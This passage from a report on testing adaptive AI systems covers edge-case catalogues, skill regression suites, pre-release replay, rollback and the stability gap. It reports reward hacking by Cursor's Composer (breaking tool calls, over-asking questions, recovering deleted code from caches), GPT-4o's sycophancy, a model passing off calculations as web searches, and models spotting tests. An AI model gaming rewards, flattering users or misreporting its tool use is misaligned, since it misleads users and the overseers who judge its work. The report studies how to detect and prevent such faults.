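p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Breaking the call earns 0, which is better than making an attempt whenever p, the chance of success, is below one half. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the sketch, a broken call now earns −1, so an attempt with any chance of success is better.

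The second failure was harder to correct. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Cursor couldn't penalise every question, because ambiguous requests often call for one. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and Cursor says editing rates would have fallen steeply without a fix. The company caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

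A catalogue could easily have missed this second failure, because a clarifying question may be an acceptable answer to any one request. The fault shows up only when somebody counts how often the model asks instead of editing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such cheating harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to finish their work are "less forgiving". They also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

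Cursor is describing its own product, and its two examples give the argument little support. In both, the reward failed to capture what users wanted. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor discarded the examples containing them before users' reactions could affect training. The company credits monitoring, not complaints, with catching the excess of questions. It doesn't report how long either behaviour lasted, or compare the amount of cheating with that in simulated training.

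The argument is more convincing for faults that a programmer notices quickly, such as code that doesn't run. Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an edit works but contains a security hole that nobody finds for a year, the user will probably keep it, and the model may be rewarded for writing it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

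The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In an early assessment, the company said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

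| Check before release | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test datasets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No release test tracked sycophancy |
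| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but it had not included the risk in its release tests, so the failure was unlisted. A few experts were uneasy about the update despite its good test results, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

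The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a faulty version could affect many of them within a few days.

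Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates.

The GPT-4o case is the clearest evidence against relying on users to be unforgiving. The people in the small trial approved of the faulty version, and ratings like theirs had probably helped to produce the fault. Coding gives somewhat better protection because a program can fail even if its author liked the agent. But feedback from GPT-4o's wider release helped OpenAI find the problem, so user feedback can expose a failure as well as hide it.

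### Monitoring a system in use

Waiting for failures to appear gets slower as developers repair them. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, describe this with a simple model. Suppose a system has M failures, each triggered by a different situation. In each round, one of the M situations arises at random, and if the system still fails there, the developer repairs it with probability r. When s failures remain, the next repair takes M / (s r) rounds on average. Repairing them all takes

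(M / r)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

rounds on average. With 1,000 failures, the first 500 repairs take about 9% of the total time, and the last ten take about 39%. The model assumes that all the situations are equally common and that repaired failures never return. Both assumptions are generous, so the last failures would probably take even longer to find in practice.

Many harms also go unreported because users don't notice or mind them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used Claude models to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

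A severe risk to users' beliefs, such as the chatbot confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. The rate of moderate or severe risk, across all three kinds of distortion, was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in those about software development. Experience with coding agents may therefore be a poor guide to the harms that arise when people ask for personal advice.

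The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they regretted it. A developer who watched only the ratings would see some of the regret but would mistake many of the conversations involving false beliefs for good service.

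Automatically reading conversations can reveal harms that ratings miss, but the researchers first had to define what to look for. They also saw each conversation separately, so they could not count a user who regretted following the advice a week later and never mentioned it. When the rate of risky conversations rose over the year to late 2025, they couldn't tell whether the models had changed or different people were leaving ratings. Monitoring can therefore detect a trend without showing that an update caused it.

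Even failures that users dislike can take weeks to trace. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made between March 4 and April 16. At first, the company couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

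Anthropic made a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, making the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and internal use. A test that never paused for an hour could not have triggered the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic released a fix on April 10, fifteen days after introducing the bug.

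Another change added an answer-length limit to the agent's standing instructions. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but performance fell by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Some of these failures can be found before a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on recent conversations with an old one. OpenAI removes identifying information, cuts each sampled conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next answer. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate how common each known kind will be.

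The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or producing forbidden sexual content. For kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, they checked whether the method had correctly predicted the rise or fall. Where they could compare it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that earlier models handled badly, the method was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

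Estimating the exact rates was harder. OpenAI reports that the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates barely changed. Among the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed most, the replay was more accurate on eight.

When the researchers ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, in which a model passed off calculations as web searches, so OpenAI could have known about the behaviour in advance. But this was the only new misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was fairly common, so finding it is little evidence that the audit would find subtler faults. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers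 blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay system and the live product.

Models classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests. This makes it less likely that a model behaves well in a replay only because it detects a test.

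Rare harms remain the main gap. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If it does appear, an automated grader still has to recognise it, which for deceptive behaviour often depends on the model's intentions appearing in its written reasoning.

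The sample also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The new model wrote only one answer per conversation, so the replay couldn't show how the conversation would continue. Flattery that builds up over several exchanges might look mild in any single answer.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files, websites and other things that change. The researchers did not want an untested model to act on live systems, so they had a second language model simulate the tool responses. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, that rose to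 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Limited release and rollback

A developer can also release an update to a small group first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This limits the number of people affected, but the developer still has to notice the fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that in August 2025 got through this kind of check and the company's other tests. The bugs were in the systems that run Claude, not in anything the model had learned.

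On August 5, one bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small trial on August 5 could not have shown the full damage, because the traffic change came more than three weeks later.

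Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules protected users but slowed the diagnosis by limiting which conversations engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on its live systems.

A short trial can also miss failures that develop only as a system keeps learning. The refund-granting customer-service agent would have passed a 50-round trial, because it failed only around round 60. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more people. These help only if the failure develops within the period and the company measures something that reveals it. GPT-4o's trial users were content with the faulty model, so a longer trial judged by the same ratings might have given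 the same result.

Rollback can be incomplete too. Restoring old weights doesn't remove notes that the faulty version wrote to users' stored memories, so the developer may have to restore or clean those. Rollback also can't undo what people have already done on the system's advice. Some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study sent messages the chatbot had drafted and immediately regretted it.

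### Automated search for new failures

A program can look for failures in situations that rarely come up in ordinary use, as the search behind SEABench did. This can expose a rare failure without waiting for a user to encounter it, but it can't show how often the failure would occur in ordinary use.

Other programs search through what a model has already done. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Composer sometimes took a shortcut, such as recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file or decompiling a Java program to reconstruct the interface it needed. A test that checks only whether the rebuilt feature works would count both as successes. Cursor found and diagnosed the shortcuts with automated monitoring agents, but it does not estimate how many others they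 missed.

Whether a search finds a failure depends on the searcher and on what it can read. After tracing the Claude Code memory bug, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the code changes that had caused it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not find it. Engineers had already identified the bug and the changes that caused it, so this task was much easier than finding an unknown bug among thousands of changes.

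Chang and colleagues propose using each discovered failure to look for similar ones. If a car fails to stop for a parked fire truck, engineers would test and repair its behaviour around all public-service vehicles stopped in traffic near pedestrians. In the Chang model, finding and repairing 1,000 separate failures takes about 15,000 rounds if each repair attempt succeeds half the time. If the failures fall into 100 equal groups and one repair can fix a whole group, the total is about 2,100 rounds, even if those repairs succeed only a quarter of the time. This reduction depends on grouping the failures correctly. The robotaxi that drove past a school bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer would fit into a group of school-bus failures, but repairing the car's predictions would not have prevented it.

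## Does revising the catalogue keep it useful?

Developers can update a stale catalogue by adding new failures as they discover them. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check for language-model applications, with new cases drawn from staff's own use of the product, reviews of releases that the check stopped, and deliberately hostile prompts. But revision can also make a catalogue worse, because whoever rewrites a test may drop a protection that still matters or record a faulty answer as the required one.

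Yi and colleagues measured the benefits and some of the damage when agents rewrite their own saved skills. Their system, Self-Regression-Test, gives each skill its own regression suite. The model's weights never changed, so the agents could learn only through their skills.

### Tests built from an agent's own history

A skill is a saved way of doing something, with instructions or code and a description of when to use it. The system keeps a record of up to 64 past uses of each skill, including failures, with the tool calls and final answer from each use. A language model writes eight tests from this history. Each test pairs a reworded past task with a condition that the agent must meet.

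| Kind of test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The answer is equivalent to one already verified | The same date, in any format |
| Trace | The agent carried out a necessary step | Removing duplicate passages before ranking them |
| Negative | The agent did not repeat a mistake from a past failure | Giving an answer that no source supports |

Trace tests are needed because a skill can lose a step and still give correct answers. Suppose an update improves how a search skill ranks passages but accidentally drops the step that removes duplicates. If the test inputs contain no duplicates, the answers stay correct and an outcome test passes, but a trace test fails because the step is missing.

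When the agent proposes a change to a skill, the system runs that skill's test suite and accepts the change if every test passes. It rejects the change immediately if critical failures make up more than half of the suite's tests. Otherwise, it reports the failures to the agent, which gets up to three attempts to fix them. The system runs the same tests on each attempt and keeps the old version if no attempt succeeds. A program checks the test conditions where it can, and five language-model votes decide the rest.

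Across six experimental settings, the system accepted 75.3% of proposals immediately, sent 16.9% to repair and rejected 7.8% outright. About three-quarters of the repairs succeeded, so the system rejected 12.0% of proposals in total. Repair mainly helped the agents keep learning. In the setting studied most closely, removing repair barely changed the loss of old abilities, but accuracy on new tasks fell from 60.9% to 57.7%.

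### Fixed and revised suites compared

That setting used Lifelong AgentBench, a collection of tasks for agents that keep learning, and ran for 1,000 rounds. The researchers set aside 500 old tasks and measured how far accuracy on them fell. They counted an old task as covered if it belonged to the same group of behaviours as at least one test. The last column of the table gives the extra running time compared with an agent that has no tests.

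| Suite | Coverage | Loss on old tasks, in points | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.7 | – |
| Fixed | 0.71 | 10.6 | 11.2% |
| New tests added, none removed | 0.81 | 8.5 | 12.6% |
| Revised every 10 rounds | 0.83 | 8.0 | 12.9% |
| Revised every 50 rounds | 0.86 | 7.3 | 14.0% |
| Revised after every update | 0.89 | 6.9 | 23.5% |

The fixed suite prevented 8.1 points of loss, and the most frequent revision prevented another 3.7. About 70% of the total benefit came from having tests at all, so even a stale suite was well worth running. Revising after every update instead of every 50 rounds prevented only another 0.4 points of loss and raised the extra running time by two-thirds.

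Revising every 10 rounds gave lower coverage than revising every 50, which is odd if more frequent revision is always better. The small differences between schedules are therefore less trustworthy than the large gap between having a suite and having none. The study also compared the schedules in only one of its twelve combinations of benchmark and learning method. In all twelve, adding a suite revised every 50 rounds raised final accuracy by 8.3 to 11.4 points on old tasks and lowered it by 0.8 to 1.5 points on new ones.

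The fixed suite probably fell behind because it was written when many skills had few recorded uses. At the start, 41% of the skills had fewer than 64, and in a separate test, coverage was only 0.66 when the system kept eight uses per skill. Changes in the old tasks don't explain the gap, since the researchers used the same 500 throughout. In a product whose users keep asking for new things, a fixed suite could fall further behind than it did here.

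Past failures were an especially valuable source of tests. The negative tests are the closest thing in this system to an edge-case catalogue, and removing them raised the loss on old tasks from 7.3 to 11.4 points. Keeping only the most recent uses of each skill also raised the loss slightly, because the early failures dropped out of the record.

The system's regular revisions also dropped some protection. Carrying the critical tests over from one revision to the next cut the loss a little further, to 7.1 points, and added 0.6 points to the running time.

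How well the tests are written may matter as much as how often anyone revises them. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2026) studied an agent that can rewrite the program that prompts its model and runs the model's commands. The program's existing tests, written before these rewrites, rejected only 25.3% of the 217 rewrites that changed its behaviour. A purpose-built suite rejected 59.9% of them, but it also wrongly rejected 4.0% of the 253 rewrites that left behaviour unchanged. The existing tests rejected none of those 253.

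To build the stronger suite, the researchers made small, deliberate changes to the code and searched for small sets of tests that detected them. Its advantage was greatest on details that ordinary tests don't check. In the part of the program that reads the model's text commands, the old suite caught 4% of the behaviour-changing rewrites and the stronger suite caught 56%. Neither suite changed during the experiment, so the gain came from more sensitive tests, not from revision. The stronger suite still missed two in five of the rewrites it should have caught.

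### Why the tests must stay fixed during a review

A test suite can change between updates, but changing it while an update is under review is dangerous. Yi and colleagues compared three ways of testing repaired skills, then checked the accepted versions on old tasks they had held back.

| Tests used during repair | Accepted repairs that did worse on old tasks |
|---|---|
| Frozen suite | 9% |
| New tests from the skill's history at each attempt | 13% |
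| New tests written with the proposed change in view | 24% |

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a faulty change has a 30% chance of passing a randomly drawn suite, and the attempted repairs do nothing. If it faces the same suite each time, and a program checks the results, its chance of acceptance stays at 30%. If it faces a new suite on the first attempt and on each of three retries, the chance that it passes at least once is

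1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

Seeing the change while writing tests biases the test writer. If the change drops a necessary step, the writer may assume the shorter procedure is correct.

Keeping tests from one update to the next also saved running time. With the same testing budget, agents lost 7.3 points on old tasks when the system kept its test suite and 8.9 points when it wrote new tests for every update. Writing new tests could match the results of the kept suite only if the extra running time rose from 14.0% to 23.1%.

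A test writer can also keep testing for old behaviour. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) altered small, publicly available programs and asked eight language models to write new tests for them. When an alteration changed what a program did, 23,977 of the 119,163 new tests failed, and over 99% of those failures would have passed on the original program. The models seemed to write those tests for the familiar original rather than the altered program they had been given.

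Whether that is a fault depends on why the program changed, because the failing tests would have caught a mistake but blocked a deliberate change. The models had only the code, which wasn't enough to tell which it was. Rewriting tests was unreliable even when edits left a program's behaviour intact. Only 79% of the new tests passed after such edits, although all the models' tests had passed on the original programs.

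Yi and colleagues avoid some of these problems by writing new tests only from the behaviour of the version already in use. They also discard any new test that this version fails, so a proposed change can't affect the standard it is judged by. But if a harmful change slips through, the system will discard any new test that would expose it, because the version in use will fail that test. The owner of an edge-case catalogue instead needs to keep each known failing case until somebody repairs the system or decides that the required behaviour was wrong.

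It also helps if the model that writes the tests is different from the agent. The researchers tried all 25 pairings of five models as agent and test writer. Every agent's combined score on old and new tasks was lowest when the same model also wrote the tests, probably because it overlooked the same things in both jobs.

### What coverage can guarantee

If the tests are reliable, coverage limits how much damage an accepted update can do. Suppose a skill is used in n old tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and the test suite covers a share c of them. Let d_i be the score on task i before the update minus the score after it, so a positive d_i is a loss.

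Assume that passing the suite guarantees that no covered task gets worse. Then d_i is zero or negative for every covered task. The other (1 − c)n tasks can each lose at most 1. The average loss is therefore

(d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n ≤ (1 − c)n / n = 1 − c.

An accepted update can cause an average loss of at most 29 points when coverage is 0.71, and at most 14 points when coverage is 0.86.

Yi and colleagues prove this limit for one update, but for a fixed suite it holds over any number of updates, because covered tasks never get worse and an uncovered task can't lose more than its whole score. A revised suite gives a weaker long-term guarantee. If a task loses its test at one revision and regains it at the next, an update in between can break it. Only tasks covered throughout have lasting protection, so the limit becomes 1 minus their share. Revision can therefore raise current coverage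 while weakening the guarantee about behaviour the system had a year ago.

In practice, the assumption about reliable tests fails. Covered tasks made up 86% of the old tasks and suffered 58% of the total loss, although under the assumption they should have suffered none. If a covered task can get worse with probability at most ε despite a pass, the limit on the expected loss rises to

1 − c + εc.

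The researchers measured ε at 2.5% for tests checked by a program and 7% for tests judged by language models. With coverage of 0.86, these values raise the limit from 14 points to about 16 and 20, respectively.

The proof also assumes that only one skill changes at a time and that coverage, c, can be measured. The researchers could estimate c because they had a known set of old tasks. The developer of a general-purpose assistant has no complete list of the behaviour that matters, so their value for c is a guess, and the calculation may omit unlisted failures.

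Even a valid limit on the average loss does little to limit the worst case. An average loss of one point could mean slightly worse answers everywhere or complete failure on one task in a hundred. The average is the wrong thing to limit if that one task is stopping for a school bus.

### Changes that the suites missed

To measure the suites' error rates, the researchers prepared 300 harmful changes and 300 harmless or useful ones. The system missed 11% of the harmful changes and blocked 8% of the others. Its miss rate was highest, at 14%, for changes that made a skill too narrow. One such update restricted a skill to a single customer, but passed all eight of the skill's tests because none involved another customer. Using twelve tests per skill cut the miss rate for this type of change to 9%.

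Changes to several skills at once were harder to judge. The researchers ran 180 trials in which an agent changed two skills that relied on the same code. When each skill had to pass only its own suite, both still worked afterwards in 71.2% of trials. Adding a test of the shared code after both changes raised this to 81.6%. The joint test caught 71% of the failures that the separate suites had missed, but only 52% in groups of five skills. In the robotaxi recall over school buses, a change to one component similarly caused a failure through another.

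The suites did worst on irreversible actions, such as sending a message before checking it, where they missed 47% of harmful changes. They also missed 34% of changes that left something behind for a later task, such as a setting that stayed switched on. Each test starts from a clean copy of the environment, so a fault that carries over from one task to the next may never appear. Even when a test catches a fault, rejecting the update can't recall a message that an earlier version has already sent.

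The researchers also tested the system on 204 real updates to agent skills from a public software project, using tests built from each skill's behaviour before the update. They counted an update as harmful if someone later had to repair old behaviour in the same skill, and 23 updates met this definition.

| The system's decision | Updates | Later needed a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 171 | 12 |
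| Accept after repair | 17 | 4 |
| Reject | 16 | 7 |

A rejected update was about six times as likely as an accepted one to need a later repair, so the tests were able to pick out risky updates. But they would have let through about half of the harmful updates. The real number of harmful updates may also be higher, since users may have put up with some failures that nobody repaired.

### When an old test blocks a good change

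A wrong test can block a correct fix, and it can also cause the fix to be undone. When Yi and colleagues planted buggy outputs in the skills' histories, the repair process turned 9% of the correct fixes back into the original bug to pass a faulty test. Retiring tests that contradicted a known right answer unblocked most of the correct fixes and cut these reversals to 2%.

Wrong tests also arose when nobody had planted them. When the researchers inspected 200 rejected updates from their main runs by hand, they found seven good fixes that a wrong test had blocked. The retirement rule can't help when a test's expected answer is wrong, so somebody has to decide, and the tests can make that easier. In a study with 18 graduate students, reviewers judged 54.8% of updates correctly when they saw only the changed text and 84.6% when they also saw the test results. They were also about a third faster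 with the test results.

A test can also become wrong because the world has changed. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed agents that learned to trade in a simulated market. In some runs, the market's pattern reversed after the agent had learned it. One learning method, SkillBoost, then proposed several new sets of trading instructions and tried each on three earlier tasks and one new one. The table shows how three of these sets changed the trading score.

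| Proposal | Earlier tasks, average | New task | All four tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| B | −2.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 |
| C | +5.3 | −8.9 | +1.7 |

SkillBoost accepts a proposal only if fewer than 25% of the tasks get worse, so with four tasks, a single decline blocks it. Proposals A and B each did worse on one earlier task and C did worse on the new one, so SkillBoost rejected all three. Without this limit, it would have chosen C, which had the highest average but did worst in the changed market. If it had judged by the two most recent tasks alone, it would have favoured B.

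B was not necessarily the right choice, since a result on one new task could be luck. But the old tests protected both abilities worth keeping and a pattern that no longer held, and the acceptance rule treated both the same. It would be better to find the cases that depend on the old pattern and correct their required behaviour than to drop all the old tests, which would also remove the protection for those abilities.

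Finding outdated answers automatically is difficult. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, planted false statements in a collection of personal documents that AI agents maintained, and also collected 47 genuine cases of statements that had gone out of date. A single check by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the known errors, although at least 93% of what it reported was correct. A similar check of a catalogue might be a useful start but could leave many outdated answers in place.

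The same study suggests that repeating the original task without an old safeguard is an easy way to check whether the safeguard is still needed. The researcher tested five past failures this way, running each task three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks. In three of those, the failure didn't happen with or without the safeguard. In the fourth, the agent didn't update a count whenever the automatic check was missing.

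Three runs are too few to justify removing a safeguard against a serious failure, because a failure that occurs in 20% of runs has about an even chance of not appearing in any of the three (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### Does a good test result predict good behaviour?

Even a current suite helps only if its results predict what the updated system will do elsewhere. Lin and colleagues tested this by trying each skill update an agent proposed on market episodes that played no part in choosing it. The results used for the choice agreed with the results on these unseen episodes only 56.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance for a simple choice between better and worse.

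Stricter rules did not make the tests more accurate. Under rules that required a clear improvement and limited losses on earlier cases, agreement was 55.8%. Harmful acceptances fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of decisions that passed over a better proposal rose from zero to 16.5%. The stricter rules made the agents safer mainly by reducing the number of changes accepted.

One reason for the poor agreement may be that success in familiar conditions did not carry over. The researchers ran an agent with one finished set of skills 50 times on each of two unseen episodes. On an episode similar to those it had learned from, the agent beat a version that had learned nothing in 43 runs. On an episode with altered conditions, it did worse than that version in 48 runs. If a catalogue had contained only cases like the first, the agent would have passed convincingly despite its failures under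 altered conditions.

A test suite may be good at detecting lost abilities but poor at judging new ones, which would explain why this result seems to clash with the success of Self-Regression-Test. Yi and colleagues used their tests mostly to check whether an agent could still do something it had done before, in tasks that can be repeated exactly. The trading agents had to predict whether a new strategy would make money in a market they had not seen.

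Lin and colleagues also found that losses were concentrated in a minority of runs. With a learning method called SkillOpt, the agent got worse at an earlier skill in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than an agent that learned nothing, whose results varied by chance. But its declines were almost twice as large as the other agent's. A developer who counted the declines without measuring their size would have preferred SkillOpt.

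### Updates that look identical to the tests

Two updates can get the same test results and still differ in safety. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simple grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Four versions of the agent's program reached the goal in five steps and scored 50 on the task, but two of them knocked the sushi out of place.

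An acceptance rule that uses only the score and the number of steps has to treat all four programs alike. Raising the pass mark can't help, because they all have the same score. The researchers found such hidden differences in four of the six grid worlds they searched.

The method, also called DoppelVet, looks for the missing information by comparing updates. Before an agent saves an update, the method searches for an alternative with identical test results but visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same starting point and asks a language model whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. It asks twice, presenting the two in opposite orders, because a model's judgment can depend on which it sees first. If the search finds no suitable alternative, the agent does not save the update.

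The researchers scored the judgments by how often a harmful update received a higher risk rating than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparison raised the average score across nine models from 0.762 to 0.940 in the grid worlds and from 0.681 to 0.826 in customer-service conversations. The strongest models had little room to improve in the grid worlds, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.994 without a comparison. In the conversations, Claude Opus 5 still improved from 0.895 to 0.937.

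Small errors can build up when an agent saves one update after another, so the researchers also let 464 grid-world programs rewrite themselves ten times. With the original acceptance rule, 30.39% of the programs at some point became less safe than they were at the start. With DoppelVet, only two programs (0.43%) did, and both had recovered by the end. DoppelVet still accepted about 90% of the safe updates.

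The benefit was much smaller when agents used the saved notes in new customer-service conversations. The agents broke a rule in 34 of 176 conversations when DoppelVet chose their notes, compared with 40 when the original rule chose them. DoppelVet chose between two notes 88 times. The choice affected whether the agents broke a rule in only 24 of those cases, and DoppelVet picked the safer note in 16 of those 24. The grid worlds are small enough to search every possible program, but nobody can list every note an assistant might write.

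A comparison also can't show that the preferred update is safe, since both updates may be harmful. But when two updates get identical results on the catalogue and still behave differently, the developer learns what the catalogue doesn't measure. In the sushi example, the developer would fix the gap by adding a case that requires the agent to leave the sushi where it was.

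## How often, and with how many cases, must an adaptive system be retested?

Even a good catalogue helps little if the developer runs it too rarely to catch new failures, or with too few trials for a pass to be good evidence that the system works.

### Losses that appear between tests

Researchers who study continual learning usually train a model on a series of tasks and test it after each one. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested after every training update instead. In one experiment, a small network learned handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Each pair took about 500 updates. To limit forgetting, the researchers used replay, drawing half of every training batch from stored earlier examples.

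For each earlier task, they recorded the lowest accuracy in any test after the network had learned that task. The table gives the averages for the digits and two harder sets of pictures.

| Updates between tests | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Four styles of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 2.0% | 15.8% |

Accuracy on the old tasks fell sharply just after the network started training on a new one, then partly recovered. The researchers called this the stability gap. A developer who tested the digit network every 100 updates would have thought its accuracy on earlier digits never fell below about 91%. In two of five runs on the photographs, testing every 100 updates missed a drop to zero accuracy on one task.

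The explanation lies in the balance between old and new examples. Replay moves the weights according to

α g_new + (1 − α) g_old

where g_new and g_old are the directions that would correct the errors on new and stored examples, and α sets their relative importance. At the start of a task, the network already handles the stored examples, so g_old is close to zero and the new data determine nearly the whole change. Once the network begins to fail the old examples, g_old grows and training restores much of what was lost.

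The drop is larger when the new task is less like the old one. In a test with rotated digits, raising the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

Storing more old data doesn't remove the gap. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, replayed all the earlier data and still saw severe drops. They suspect that training takes a bad path between two good sets of weights and that a better path exists, but their attempt to find one brought no clear and consistent benefit. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports smaller drops when training phases in new examples gradually. This may still not be enough, because *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) notes that the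 gap can appear even when successive tasks come from the same distribution.

Language models show a similar pattern. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of medical text and tested it every 5 billion. Its average score on four medical tests fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then rose above its starting level. The model's ability to predict medical text improved steadily throughout, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the drop.

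Accuracy doesn't always recover after an update lowers it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about invented people and then introduced new people. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates and, without replay, climbed back only to about 20%. When the researchers retrained the model on half of the old questions, it answered at least 96% of the other half correctly, so it still had most of the information. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores on some tasks fell, occasionally to zero, and rebounded during later training.

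These models are small, and nobody relied on them while they learned. If a company trains in private and releases only the finished version, a temporary loss harms no one. The loss matters for a system that serves people while its weights change. It could also affect a company that releases new versions as often as Cursor does, since it might release one during the loss.

Frequent tests can mislead too if the developer reacts to each one. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) found an early drop and partial recovery in a small Qwen3 model, and points out that an early test alone would miss the recovery. In *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), by contrast, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on scheduling problems rose from 13% to 23% after one round of training but was back at 13% by the sixth.

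Each version of an adaptive system needs testing before people use it, and testing on fixed dates is a poor substitute. If an assistant learns every day, a monthly test leaves about 29 daily states untested. Where testing every state is impossible, the developer can let a separate copy of the system learn and release only copies that have passed.

### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

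p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.
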